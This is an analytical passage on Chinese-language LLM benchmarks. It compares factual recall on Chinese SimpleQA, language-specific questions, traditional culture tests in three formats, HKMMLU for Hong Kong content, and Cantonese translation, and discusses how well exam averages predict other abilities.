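Factual recall rises steeply with model size, unlike minimal-pair scores for grammar. *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,000 questions with short answers that don't change over time. A language model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Qwen2.5 answered 11.1% correctly with 1.5 billion parameters, 26.6% with 7 billion, 38.8% with 32 billion and 48.4% with 72 billion. The same family's minimal-pair scores barely changed over most of that range.

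The scores are low partly because He and colleagues discarded about 37% of their first 10,000 questions because four strong models, including GPT-4o, had all answered them correctly. GPT-4o scored 59.3% on the final set. It would have scored about 74% if the discarded questions had stayed in and it had answered the same share of the rest correctly.

Rankings changed with the topic. OpenAI's o1-preview led overall with 63.8% correct, just ahead of ByteDance's Doubao-pro with 61.9%. On Chinese culture, Doubao had an F-score of 61.8 and o1-preview 45.7. The F-score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Chinese models also did relatively well on CMMLU's China-specific subjects. Letting models search the web cut GPT-4o's lead over the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 42.4 points to 9.3, so a low score for recalling facts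 matters less for a chatbot that can look things up.

The best scores have since risen. The best of the six models listed in *DeepSeek-V4* scored 85.9%. DeepSeek-V4's own scores ranged from 71.5% to 84.4% across its sizes and modes, with the highest from DeepSeek-V4-Pro in its strongest reasoning mode, while its two base models were only a point apart on C-Eval. Small differences between reports may come from the marking, since developers use different judges. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), for example, used the open model gpt-oss-120b, while He and colleagues used OpenAI's paid service.

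Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) separated knowledge from language more directly in *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering*. They wrote general and language-specific questions in nine languages, including Chinese. The general questions came from Wikipedia articles that exist in many languages, and the language-specific questions came from articles that exist in only one. For example, a general question in Chinese asks for the capital of Lombardy. The table gives F-scores for the Chinese questions.

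| Model | General | Chinese-specific |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.9 | 52.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.3 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.5 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.2 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.5 | 11.8 |

GPT-4o understood questions in Chinese, so poor Chinese can't explain its score of 24.0. Articles that exist in only one language also tend to cover more obscure subjects, which probably explains part of every model's drop. Obscurity doesn't explain the 28-point gap between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, because both answered the same questions. The gap is more than four standard errors, even with only 96 specific questions in Chinese.

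Translating the questions into English first usually helped models on the general questions and hurt them on the specific ones. Models may therefore recall local facts best in the language they learned them in, although translation can also garble names.

### Chinese culture in three formats

Exam suites list the right answer among the options, which may hide gaps in recall. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models*, tested ten models on traditional Chinese culture with 456 multiple-choice, 144 fill-in and 29 short-answer questions. They turned off web search and reasoning modes.

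All ten models did worst on short-answer questions. GPT-5.1 got 89.7% of the multiple-choice questions right but only 20.7% of the short-answer ones. Moonshot's Kimi-K2 got 82.8% of the short-answer questions right and every question in the other two formats. One short-answer question asked for any three poems about the winter solstice, and GPT-5.1 offered "River Snow" and "Cold Food Festival", neither of which is about the solstice.

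There are 29 short-answer questions, so each is worth 3.4 percentage points. GPT-5.1's score of 20.7% is six correct answers, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 35%. Kimi-K2 answered 24 correctly, a difference far too large to be chance, but 29 questions are too few to rank models that are only a few answers apart.

The drop between formats is harder to interpret because each format had its own questions, and the short-answer ones may have been more difficult. Marking the short answers also required judgement. Two researchers graded each one, and a third settled disagreements. They marked one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers wrong because it was too brief. The questions came from a 2018 contest and were available online, so some of the perfect scores may reflect memorised answers. A better test would put the same new questions to each model in all three formats.

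Chinese models led American ones by 6.5 points on multiple choice, 10.7 on fill-in questions and 16.4 on short answers. The short-answer gap depends heavily on GPT-5.1, one of only four American models. If it had scored 60%, the gap would have been less than 7 points.

### Hong Kong and Cantonese

The mainland suites also leave out regional varieties of Chinese. People in Hong Kong write in traditional characters and mostly speak Cantonese, which differs from Mandarin in grammar and vocabulary. *Measuring Hong Kong Massive Multi-Task Language Understanding* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced HKMMLU, which has 26,698 multiple-choice questions in 66 subjects, including Hong Kong law and history. Almost a third of the questions come from a Taiwanese suite.

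DeepSeek-V3 did best with 74.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 70.3%. Larger models did better within each family. Qwen2.5, for example, rose from 50.3% with 3 billion parameters to 69.1% with 72 billion.

The script itself made little difference. The 20 models averaged 57.0% in traditional characters and 56.7% after conversion to simplified ones. The largest change was a 3.5-point drop for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tuned on traditional Chinese.

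Cao and colleagues say that scores are well below those on CMMLU. As a rough comparison, DeepSeek-V3.2, a successor to DeepSeek-V3, scored 14 to 16 points higher on CMMLU and C-Eval than DeepSeek-V3 did here. Hong Kong content can't explain all of that difference, since the newer model was a base model tested with solved examples. The scores expected from guessing may also differ. Cao and colleagues write that each question has two or three options, but one model scored only 30.6% in STEM, which suggests that many questions have four.

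The gap between understanding Cantonese and writing it is clearer in translation. The table compares exam accuracy with translation scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Exam questions (%) | Cantonese to Mandarin | Mandarin to Cantonese |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.8 | 72.2 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4o | 70.3 | 71.1 | 41.1 |
| Llama-3-Taiwan-70B | 67.4 | 64.9 | 62.1 |
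| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.7 | 62.9 | 48.3 |

GPT-4o beat Claude on the exam and at translating from Cantonese, but Claude was better at translating into it. Llama-3-Taiwan-70B was the best of all 20 models at translating into Cantonese, although its exam score was 7 points below DeepSeek-V3's. Translations were scored by their overlap with a reference, so a good translation that uses other words can score low, but this is unlikely to explain why GPT-4o scored 30 points lower translating into Cantonese than from it.

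### Do exam averages predict the rest?

CMMLU scores correlated strongly with scores on English tests, which could support the argument that models good at exams tend to be good at most things, so one average is enough. But Li and colleagues included no Chinese models in that comparison.

Ten models, from Qwen2.5-3B to GPT-4o, have published scores on both Chinese SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, and the simplified-character version of HKMMLU. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.89, so exam scores largely predict factual recall in Chinese, at least among models that differ this much in size.

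The exam score is less reliable for choosing between two models. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B have almost the same exam score, 57.5% and 56.9%, but Llama answers 38.3% of the recall questions correctly and Qwen 26.6%. Qwen2.5-14B scores 7 points higher than Llama-3.1-70B on the exam but 3 points lower on recall.

For grammar, there is too little evidence to support the reply. Five models have published scores on both ZhoBLiMP and Chinese SimpleQA. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.72, but it falls to about 0.2 without the smallest model. Rankings can differ even between two grammar tests. Song and colleagues found that rankings on SLING and CLiMP had a correlation of 0.79 for multilingual models but only 0.42 for Chinese-only ones, partly because of CLiMP's faulty pairs.
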